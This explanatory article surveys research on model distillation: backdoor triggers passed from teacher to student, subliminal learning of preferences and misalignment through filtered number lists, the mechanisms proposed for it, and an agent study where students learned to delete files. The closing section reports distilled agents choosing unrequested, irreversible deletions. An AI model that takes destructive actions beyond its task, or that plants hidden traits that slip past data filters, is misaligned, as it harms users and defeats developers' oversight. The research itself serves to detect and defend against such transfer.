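# What Student Models Inherit From Their Teachers Through Distillation

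## Distillation and what a student can pick up from its teacher

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to give a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large, expensive one. But the teacher's outputs also reflect the rest of its behavior, including habits the developer doesn't want to copy or has never noticed. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how much of this behavior the student picks up, and how.

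The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, a network may give a tiny probability that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that probability is many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. A student that matches all of these probabilities learns which things resemble each other as well as which answer is right.

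On a test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors and a small network made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained as a student to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias toward answering "3" by an amount tuned on that same test set. Its knowledge of 3s must have come from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

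### How language models are distilled

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make the model answer questions politely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

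In the experiments, researchers often create a teacher by fine-tuning a model to have some tendency, then make a student from the original model or a smaller one from the same family. Many use a released chat model as the base.

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the developer fine-tunes the student on the text. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the teacher's answer and $p$ for the student's probabilities, the loss that training tries to lower is

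$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The method needs nothing from the teacher except text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for machine translation, using for each sentence only the best translation that the teacher's search turned up. That one translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German to English, and 2.3% for Thai to English. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

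Logit distillation uses the teacher's probabilities, $q$, for every token in the vocabulary $V$:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_t \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Lowering this loss is equivalent to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change. The developer must be able to read the teacher's probabilities, which usually requires having its weights.

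A made-up example shows how much more the probabilities reveal. Suppose a teacher has acquired a mild preference for purple, the prompt is "My favourite colour is", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The last two columns of the table show how much one training step pushes each of the student's logits, before scaling by the learning rate. This push is the target probability minus the student's current probability.

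| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Push from one sampled "blue" | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| green | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| red | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

The teacher's most likely output is "blue", and training on that one token slightly lowers the student's probability of "purple". The full probabilities show the teacher's preference at once. Sampled text carries the same information, because the updates average out to the last column over very many samples, but it is very noisy. A batch of 20 samples has a 36% chance of containing no "purple". If the developer always takes the teacher's top choice, "purple" never appears.

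When the two other methods use text written by the teacher, the student only practises continuing text the teacher would write. Working alone, it may make a mistake the teacher would not make, and its training has not covered how to continue from there. On-policy distillation addresses this weakness. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had the student write the answers and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each point in them. The loss has the same form as in logit distillation, but $y$ now comes from the student. Writing new answers throughout training takes extra computation, which is one reason *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) covers only training on fixed text.

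### Why developers distil

The main reason to use distillation is that it takes less compute. The usual alternative for teaching a small model to reason is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compared the two methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, starting from the same checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. These hours don't include training the teacher, so the comparison is fair only if the teacher already exists.

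The Chinese company DeepSeek found much the same with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, on every benchmark in the comparison, a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 beat a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1's small models by sequence distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how two of them were made by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's writing, with no reinforcement learning.

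Alibaba's Qwen group distilled its six lightweight Qwen3 models in two phases, first with text from larger Qwen3 models and then on-policy. Google used distillation throughout the Gemma 3 family. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) says that pretraining matched the teacher's probabilities on a sample of 256 tokens at each position, and that a large instruction-tuned teacher also guided later training. *Gemma 2* (2024) notes that Google had already used distillation for Gemini 1.5. Any trait that distillation passes on can therefore reach models that people use.

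### Traits, backdoors and filtering

A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a mood, a habit of refusing or a willingness to blackmail. Researchers usually measure a trait by giving the model many prompts and calculating the share of responses that show it. The trait that most worries safety researchers is misalignment, which means pursuing goals that the model's developers and users did not choose, for example by deceiving them.

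A backdoor is a trait that stays hidden unless a particular input, the trigger, is present. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever the meaningless string "tq" appeared in a request. An attacker wants the backdoor behaviour to appear reliably when the trigger is present and the model to behave normally otherwise, so that ordinary testing misses the backdoor.

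The obvious defence against unwanted traits is to filter out training examples that show or mention them. Google, for instance, filtered unsafe and toxic model outputs from Gemma 3's later training data. A filter, whether a list of keywords, a person or another model, can remove only what it detects. In on-policy distillation, there is no teacher text to filter, because the teacher influences the student only through its probabilities.

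### Four routes to the same trait

When a student has the same trait as its teacher, the simplest explanation is that the trait was visible in the training data. For example, a teacher that refuses too often writes refusals, and a student trained on them learns to do the same. Filtering should work in this case, because someone who reads the data can find the examples that show the trait.

Removing every clear case may still leave milder or related behaviour behind. A somewhat reckless teacher might write answers that are each acceptable but a little careless, and the student might generalise from carelessness to recklessness. Training on narrow examples can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned on subjects far from programming, a result discussed in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov,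 Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not distillation from a misaligned teacher, but it shows that a model can acquire a trait that none of its training examples displays.

The data may also carry a statistical trace with no meaning. Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for many purposes, so a teacher with a new preference may write slightly different numbers when asked for random ones. A student that learns these differences can learn the preference too, an effect known as subliminal learning. Filtering the data by meaning will not remove the trace. It is hard to prove that a trace is meaningless, since researchers may have missed the meaning. These experiments often use bare number sequences because they leave little room for hidden meaning.

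Finally, the student might have shown the trait even if its teacher did not have it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they also distilled from a teacher with no backdoor. Its students complied with about 10% of harmful requests, or about 20% when the distillation data consisted of mathematics problems. Without this comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed all of the harmful compliance in the backdoored teacher's students to that teacher.

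### Telling the routes apart

The simplest control is the base model before distillation. A student that shows the behaviour at the same rate as the base model has inherited nothing measurable. However, this control cannot show what the same training would have done with a harmless teacher. In the experiment by De Muri and colleagues, switching to mathematics data doubled the rate of harmful compliance, even though the teacher was harmless in both cases.

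A useful control is a student trained in the same way on the same kind of data, but from a clean teacher, one without the trait being studied. Mansurov and colleagues used this control to study whether knowledge of a test can pass through distillation. They fine-tuned a teacher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had it write number sequences, and trained a small Qwen model on the numbers. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.26% to 29.80%, but a student of a clean teacher reached 28.28%. The two students differed by about 1.5 percentage points, or three questions on a 198-question test. Results on ARC-Challenge, a longer test of school science, are much more convincing. The student of the test-trained teacher scored 56.31%, and the student of the clean one scored 47.44%.

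Training students on the same prompts without a teacher can also help. Sumit and colleagues distilled on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained their trigger, "tq". They then trained other students on the same prompts, using the fixed refusal as the answer to those 150 and human-written answers for the rest. They measured selectivity, which is how often a model gives the refusal when the prompt contains "tq", minus how often it does so for six other two-letter strings. With the trigger at the end of the request, Llama students averaged 0.910 with a backdoored teacher and 0.886 without a teacher, so the 150 examples were enough to install the backdoor in Llama even without a teacher. Qwen students scored 0.513 with a teacher and 0.013 without one, so for them the teacher mattered a great deal.

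It is less clear what the Qwen students got from the teacher. Those trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities reached 0.398, though their 150 triggered examples contained the same refusal as those of the students without a teacher. The difference must come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a model fits text from its own family more easily than human text, which may leave it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, removing the teacher changes the style of the data as well as the source of the trait, and a large gap between students with and without a teacher does not by itself prove that the ordinary answers carried the backdoor.

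Researchers can't tell from these comparisons whether a student picked up a trait from obvious examples of it, from milder behaviour, or from statistical traces in the data. To find out, they have to alter the data. For instance, they can filter out the obvious examples, then the doubtful ones, and check each time whether the student still picks up the trait.

All of these experiments need to be repeated with several training seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed can give a noticeably different model. Sumit and colleagues trained three Llama teachers with the same recipe and the trigger at the end of the request. The teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, but all three students ended up near 0.91. A researcher who trained only one teacher could conclude that distillation sharpened the backdoor moderately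 or enormously, depending on the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with only one seed. That is a minor worry for the gap of nearly nine points on ARC-Challenge, but a serious one for the gap on GPQA, which is only three questions.

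## Number sequences that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. In their main experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls passes it on to a student through lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

The teacher and the student begin as the same model. The researchers turn one copy into the teacher by adding a system prompt, the standing instruction that a chat model reads before a conversation starts. The prompt tells the model that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with this love. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code and give the remaining steps:

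1. The teacher receives a few numbers and a request to continue the list with up to ten more. It writes 30,000 continuations.
2. A filter throws out every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the owl prompt. This copy is the student.
4. They fine-tune a control student in the same way, on numbers from a model that had no owl prompt.
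5. They ask both students for their favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. Their students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper. Preferences also passed through computer code. When the teacher was misaligned, its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. *Was it owl a dream*, a blog post about the effect, gives 666 as an example of a removed number. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

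OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, so later researchers have worked with models whose weights anyone can download. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B. When they tested preferences for politicians, the Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though more weakly than numbers.

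Two of their findings are harder to explain. They expected single digits to carry less of the preference than three-digit numbers, since the teacher has fewer choices to make, but single digits carried more. The training also affected more than which animal the students chose. When asked for a favourite animal, the Qwen control student gave a proper answer about 99% of the time, but students of teachers with an animal preference did so only about half the time. Most of the other answers were in the wrong format or drifted into discussing the preference.

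### Why shared initialisation matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why teacher and student need to be the same model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let $f(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on all the distillation inputs. Training moves the teacher by a small amount $D$, to $\theta_0 + D$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that lists how much each output changes for a small change in each weight, so the teacher's outputs are approximately

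$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + JD.$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to match these outputs. With squared loss, it tries to lower

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + D)\rVert^2.$$

At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is $J^\top\left(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0 + D)\right) \approx -J^\top J D$. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the student's first step is $s = \eta J^\top J D$. Its inner product with the teacher's change is

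$$D^\top s = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\,\lVert JD\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the distillation inputs are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs.

The result applies to the trait as well as the weights. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss for answering "owl". Then $D$ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, so any small step with a positive component along $D$ also lowers it. The student gets slightly better at answering "owl" by matching the teacher's outputs on numbers.

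The argument also holds for language models, although they use a different loss. In logit distillation, the matrix $J^\top F J$ replaces $J^\top J$, where $F$ is the covariance matrix of the softmax probabilities, and it is also positive semidefinite. When the student trains on sampled text, the argument holds only on average.

A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, $K$, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Its first step is $\eta K^\top$ times the whole difference in outputs, and the inner product of that step with $D$ can be positive or negative. If the two networks have different architectures, $D$ is not a possible change to the student's weights.

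The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect, since $\lVert JD\rVert^2$ can be tiny, and it does not cover every behaviour that changed in the teacher. For example, a network might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $a + 2b$ on number prompts. If the teacher raises $a$ by 0.1 and leaves $b$ alone, the student's first step is proportional to $(0.1, 0.2)$, whose dot product with the teacher's change is positive. But a behaviour that increases with $a - b$ becomes stronger in the teacher, while this step makes it weaker in the student.

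The theorem also does not cover a long training run. After the first step, the student is no longer at $\theta_0$, its Jacobian has changed, and later steps could undo the early progress. Zhang and Chen stress this gap between the local result and practical distillation. Finally, the owl teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so its $D$ is zero. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note that Cloud and colleagues also got the effect from fine-tuned teachers, which the theorem does describe. Extending the argument to a prompted teacher requires evidence that the prompt acts like a small change inside the network.

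### A digit classifier trained on noise

A small image classifier lets researchers check what happens over many steps. In the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student learned about 3s from a teacher's outputs on other digits. Cloud and colleagues trained their student without any digit images. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that don't represent anything. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise, without seeing any labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

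In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of the digit-classification loss. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. To test whether this weak alignment mattered, they removed the shared component from every update where the alignment was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, yet the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. In this network, many small effects in a consistent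 direction account for nearly all of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies a similar accumulation in language models by tracking a trait's direction through fine-tuning.

The size of the teacher's change also matters. As Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, their students first improved and then got worse, because a teacher that has changed a lot no longer fits the linear approximation. They also showed that sharing weights does not guarantee that a student inherits the change. They trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained students only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A small fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while a small convolutional network passed on essentially none. In the convolutional network,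 the change that caused the confusion barely affected the digit outputs.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the student's digit outputs instead of its weights. If the teacher takes one step on one image, matching the auxiliary outputs changes the student's digit scores by a matrix of the form $MM^\top$ times the direction that lowers the teacher's loss, so the change never points against that direction. The matrix's rank is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so a student that matches very few of them can recover only part of what the teacher learned. This exact form no longer holds over many teacher steps, but Li and colleagues argue that a component of it persists.

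### Looking for the preference in the numbers

The theorem doesn't show which numbers pass on a preference for owls. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed that the preference passes through entangled tokens. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in a space with only a few thousand dimensions, so some of their representations have to overlap. Raising the probability of one overlapping token then raises the probability of the other. If "owl" overlaps with "087", a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same becomes more likely to say "owl".

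Zur and colleagues also changed a model's preference without training it. When the system prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23, the model named the cat as its favourite animal 90% of the time, up from 1%. Numbers entangled with an animal were also more common in lists from teachers that preferred that animal than in other teachers' lists. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, its student still named the owl in about 28% of answers, down from 60%. Unlikely tokens therefore contribute to the transfer.

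Other evidence counts against entangled tokens as the main cause. A comment on the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* cites a test in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the teacher's answers. Every number stayed in the data, but transfer dropped sharply, so the order of the numbers must matter. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained students only on tokens that were not entangled and still saw the effect. *Was it owl a dream* found that telling a small Llama model to love an animal raised the score of the animal's name from layer to layer, while the scores of its supposedly entangled numbers stayed flat. Its author did the work in one night and calls it inconclusive.

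*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested entanglement more directly. In a specially built setup using noise, a trait leaked to the student when the trait's token overlapped with others, but did not leak at all when the researchers removed the overlap, which shows that overlap can carry a trait. With ordinary number lists, however, the effect was small, and the paper leaves open the possibility that other tokens carry most of a preference.

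Schrodi and colleagues proposed divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. A teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might choose the same digits at all but a few positions. When Schrodi and colleagues left these positions out of the training loss, the effect disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). This is strong evidence that the signal in that data is at these positions, but it does not explain why learning a few unusual digits should change a model's favourite animal.

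Whatever the signal is, it's hard to detect in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from those of a teacher with no preference. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues looked inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed direction that, when added to this stream, shifts the model's behaviour toward a trait. They defined the teacher's vector as the average difference that the trait prompt makes:

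$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $h$ is the state of the stream just before the model starts its answer. The student's vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average difference that fine-tuning makes when both the student and the original model have a neutral prompt. During training the student's vector turned steadily toward the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little similarity, about 0.1.

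Similar vectors could still be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues tested whether the vectors were necessary and sufficient in both models. When they kept the trait prompt but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the vector replaced the prompt. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the student model before any fine-tuning produced much of the preference. Resetting the trained student to its original value along that direction removed more than half of the preference, but enough remained that they do not claim a complete explanation.

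This account covers prompted teachers, which the theorem does not. Adding a fixed vector to the activations works like changing a bias term in the network, so a prompt that acts like a vector also acts like a small change in weights. The vector has semantic effects, such as talk of owls, and model-specific effects, such as a slight preference for certain digits. The filter removes only the semantic effects. The student can fit the remaining digit preference by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. Students also learned random vectors, though their behaviour then showed no recognisable trait.

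The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly each teacher's vector could steer the untrained Qwen model and how often a trained student named the animal. The two measures had a correlation of 0.752. Steering failed completely for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of them transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the preference did not transfer in the usual two passes through the data, although it did after ten.

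Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict numbers written by a model with that trait. The vectors reliably helped when both were the same model. But vectors from OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, which belongs to a different family. This fits the finding that number lists fail to pass preferences between families, although this experiment measured prediction and did not train students across families. Traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher writes about a broader range of subjects.

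*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) partly supports this account and partly contradicts it. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. Noise has no meaning, so this is good evidence that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the shared weights. But students imitated a steering vector only when their teachers were steered, not when they were prompted. Blank and colleagues found the opposite for prompted teachers, mostly in Qwen, and nobody has explained the difference.

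### Training settings that make or break the effect

Blank and colleagues got the effect only with LoRA, and only with optimisers such as Adam that scale the step for each weight separately. Full fine-tuning did not produce it in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Neither did plain gradient descent, although it fitted the numbers about as well. Plain gradient descent seems to fail because a few LoRA weights have very large gradients, which overwhelm the weak signal along the teacher's vector. When the researchers froze the 10% of weights that Adam scaled down most and gave the rest a common scale, the effect returned.

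Nief and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the preference grew and then shrank as they raised the rank, which sets the size of the correction. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The system prompt had an even larger effect. The table gives the percentage of answers containing "wolf" from students of a teacher that preferred wolves. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

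| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The system prompts differ only in whether they call the Qwen model "Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" or "ChatGPT, created by OpenAI". At rank 8, a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. The name works almost like a backdoor trigger. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the preference.

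Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is probably too strong. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt used a steered teacher and got transfer with full fine-tuning, and also with plain gradient descent after a long search for good settings. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the gradient-descent result. They found that students can learn a steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently. The digit classifier doesn't use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with GPT-4.1, but these can't settle the question because OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works.

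When a student doesn't pick up its teacher's preference, the way it was trained may be the reason. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best predicted a teacher's numbers. In theory, with enough unfiltered data, this is the prompt the teacher had. On Qwen data, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. The method also worked on some data from which students had learned no preference. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, for example by updating only the table that turns tokens into vectors, some models that had seemed immune acquired the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues hoped that Ministral's apparent immunity might show how to avoid the problem, but Ministral might also acquire a preference under other training settings.

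### Drift, selective reporting and related traits

Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's answer to an open question such as "What is your favourite animal?" *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model trained on number sequences that did not come from a biased teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on these sequences barely changed the model's preferences. A second version, which the paper calls random fine-tuning, raised the probability of "panda" from 0.65% to 1.59% and of "elephant" from 4.26% to 7.36%, and lowered "dog" from 15.97% to 12.97%. Without a control student, drift of this size could be mistaken for subliminal learning. This problem does not affect the gap between 60% and 12% in the GPT-4.1 experiment, because the 12% comes from a control student.

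Selective reporting is a more serious concern. Zur and colleagues count only 7 successful transfers among the 18 animals that Cloud and colleagues tried with Qwen. Van der Weijden and colleagues point out that the original paper does not explain how the further traits were chosen. In their own Qwen experiments, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did, so reporting only cats and owls would be misleading. Choosing the best LoRA rank for each animal after seeing the results can also make the effect look more reliable than it is.

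In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) avoided much of this problem by measuring every pairing of teacher trait and student trait within a set. For 30 colours, for example, they trained one student from each colour-loving teacher and calculated how much the log-probability of each colour rose in each student. They did the same for other sets of traits, several models and several kinds of data, for a total of 30 conditions and 900 students.

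Students often picked up a preference related to the teacher's. The student of an emerald-loving teacher, for example, could gain more for "green" than for "emerald". In all 30 conditions, gains were larger among related traits than among unrelated ones. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of the 900 cases (75.3%). The teacher's trait came first in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected if it had no advantage over the other 29. A test that looks only for the teacher's exact trait will therefore miss part of the transfer.

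Zhao and Zhong also used the full set of combinations to compare the explanations more fairly, calculating how well several measures predicted which traits would rise across 12 Qwen settings. The effect of steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector correlated with the actual gains at 0.35 to 0.81. Two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations from −0.13 to 0.44, and most were close to zero. The overall shift in the teacher's number probabilities predicted the gains better than the entangled-token measures did, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.72. This suggests that the preference is spread over many small changes in the numbers rather than concentrated in a few entangled ones.

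### Shifting a preference without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo used no teacher model. They filled nearly 20,000 lists with numbers between 0 and 999 from an ordinary random number generator. After training a small Llama model on all the lists, they estimated how much each number in them had pushed the model toward or away from naming the elephant. They then trained the original model again on the same lists, but left the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants out of the loss.

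The new student named the elephant in 80% of answers, up from 17% for the original model. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest toward elephants brought the rate down to almost zero, while leaving out a random 27% of the numbers changed it little. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but the rate for polar bears hardly changed.

The gradient argument partly explains this. Each number a model trains on slightly shifts its preference among animals, and with random numbers these shifts mostly cancel out. They no longer cancel if someone removes the numbers that shift the preference in one direction. A teacher with a preference may have a similar effect by choosing some numbers slightly more often than others.

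Long and Paulo also tested whether a few numbers were responsible, as the divergence-token account might suggest. They ranked all the numbers by their effect on the elephant preference and left out a different tenth each time. The elephant rate rose steadily across the ranking, from 1% to 50%, so numbers in the middle mattered too. This does not rule out divergence tokens in data from a real teacher, where most positions may carry no preference.

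Long and Paulo used the model's own gradients to choose the numbers, so a shift this large is unlikely to arise by chance. The best numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in seed or data order. When they ranked the numbers with the original model instead of the one already trained on the random lists, the elephant rate reached only 25% to 28%.

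## An agent that learns to delete files from harmless tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as one that lists files and another that deletes them. A run is the record of what the agent wrote and which tools it called. Developers can train a small agent on the runs of a larger one, and these runs show far more of the teacher's behaviour than the number lists through which a teacher can pass on a love of owls. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student trained on runs that contain no deletions can still pick up a habit of deleting things.

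### How the experiment works

In the main experiment, teacher and student start as the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

1. The researchers fine-tune one copy on 150 tasks where deletion is the right answer, such as purging expired database records. This copy becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher writes runs for 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files, searching records and writing reports.
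3. A filter discards every run that contains a destructive word or tool name, such as "delete", "purge" or "rm". A language model acting as a judge removes further runs.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining runs. This copy is the student.
5. They give the student ambiguous tasks, where deletion is possible but nobody has asked for it.

The runs are very short. When the task was to record the results of a load test, the teacher wrote one sentence naming the report tool, and the filter kept the run. The original model answered the same request with a numbered plan to generate a report and then archive it. When the task was to record the outcome of an incident review, the teacher proposed deleting the review file, and the filter discarded the run.

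An ambiguous task might ask the agent to handle an account that broke the terms of service. The agent can terminate the account, but it can also suspend it, flag it for review or make a backup. Dang and colleagues define an agent's deletion propensity as

$$P_{\text{del}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\sum_{a \in A_{\text{delete}}} \pi_\theta(a \mid t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the set of ambiguous tasks, $A_{\text{delete}}$ is the set of destructive actions and $\pi_\theta(a \mid t)$ is the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ on task $t$. In practice they look at the agent's first substantive action on each task and count the share that are destructive. Looking around first, for example by listing a directory, doesn't count either way.

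### What the biased teacher adds

The students of deletion-prone teachers chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untouched model. In a test where the agent acted over several turns, 33.9% of the students' episodes ended in irreversible destruction, compared with 6.4% of the untouched model's.

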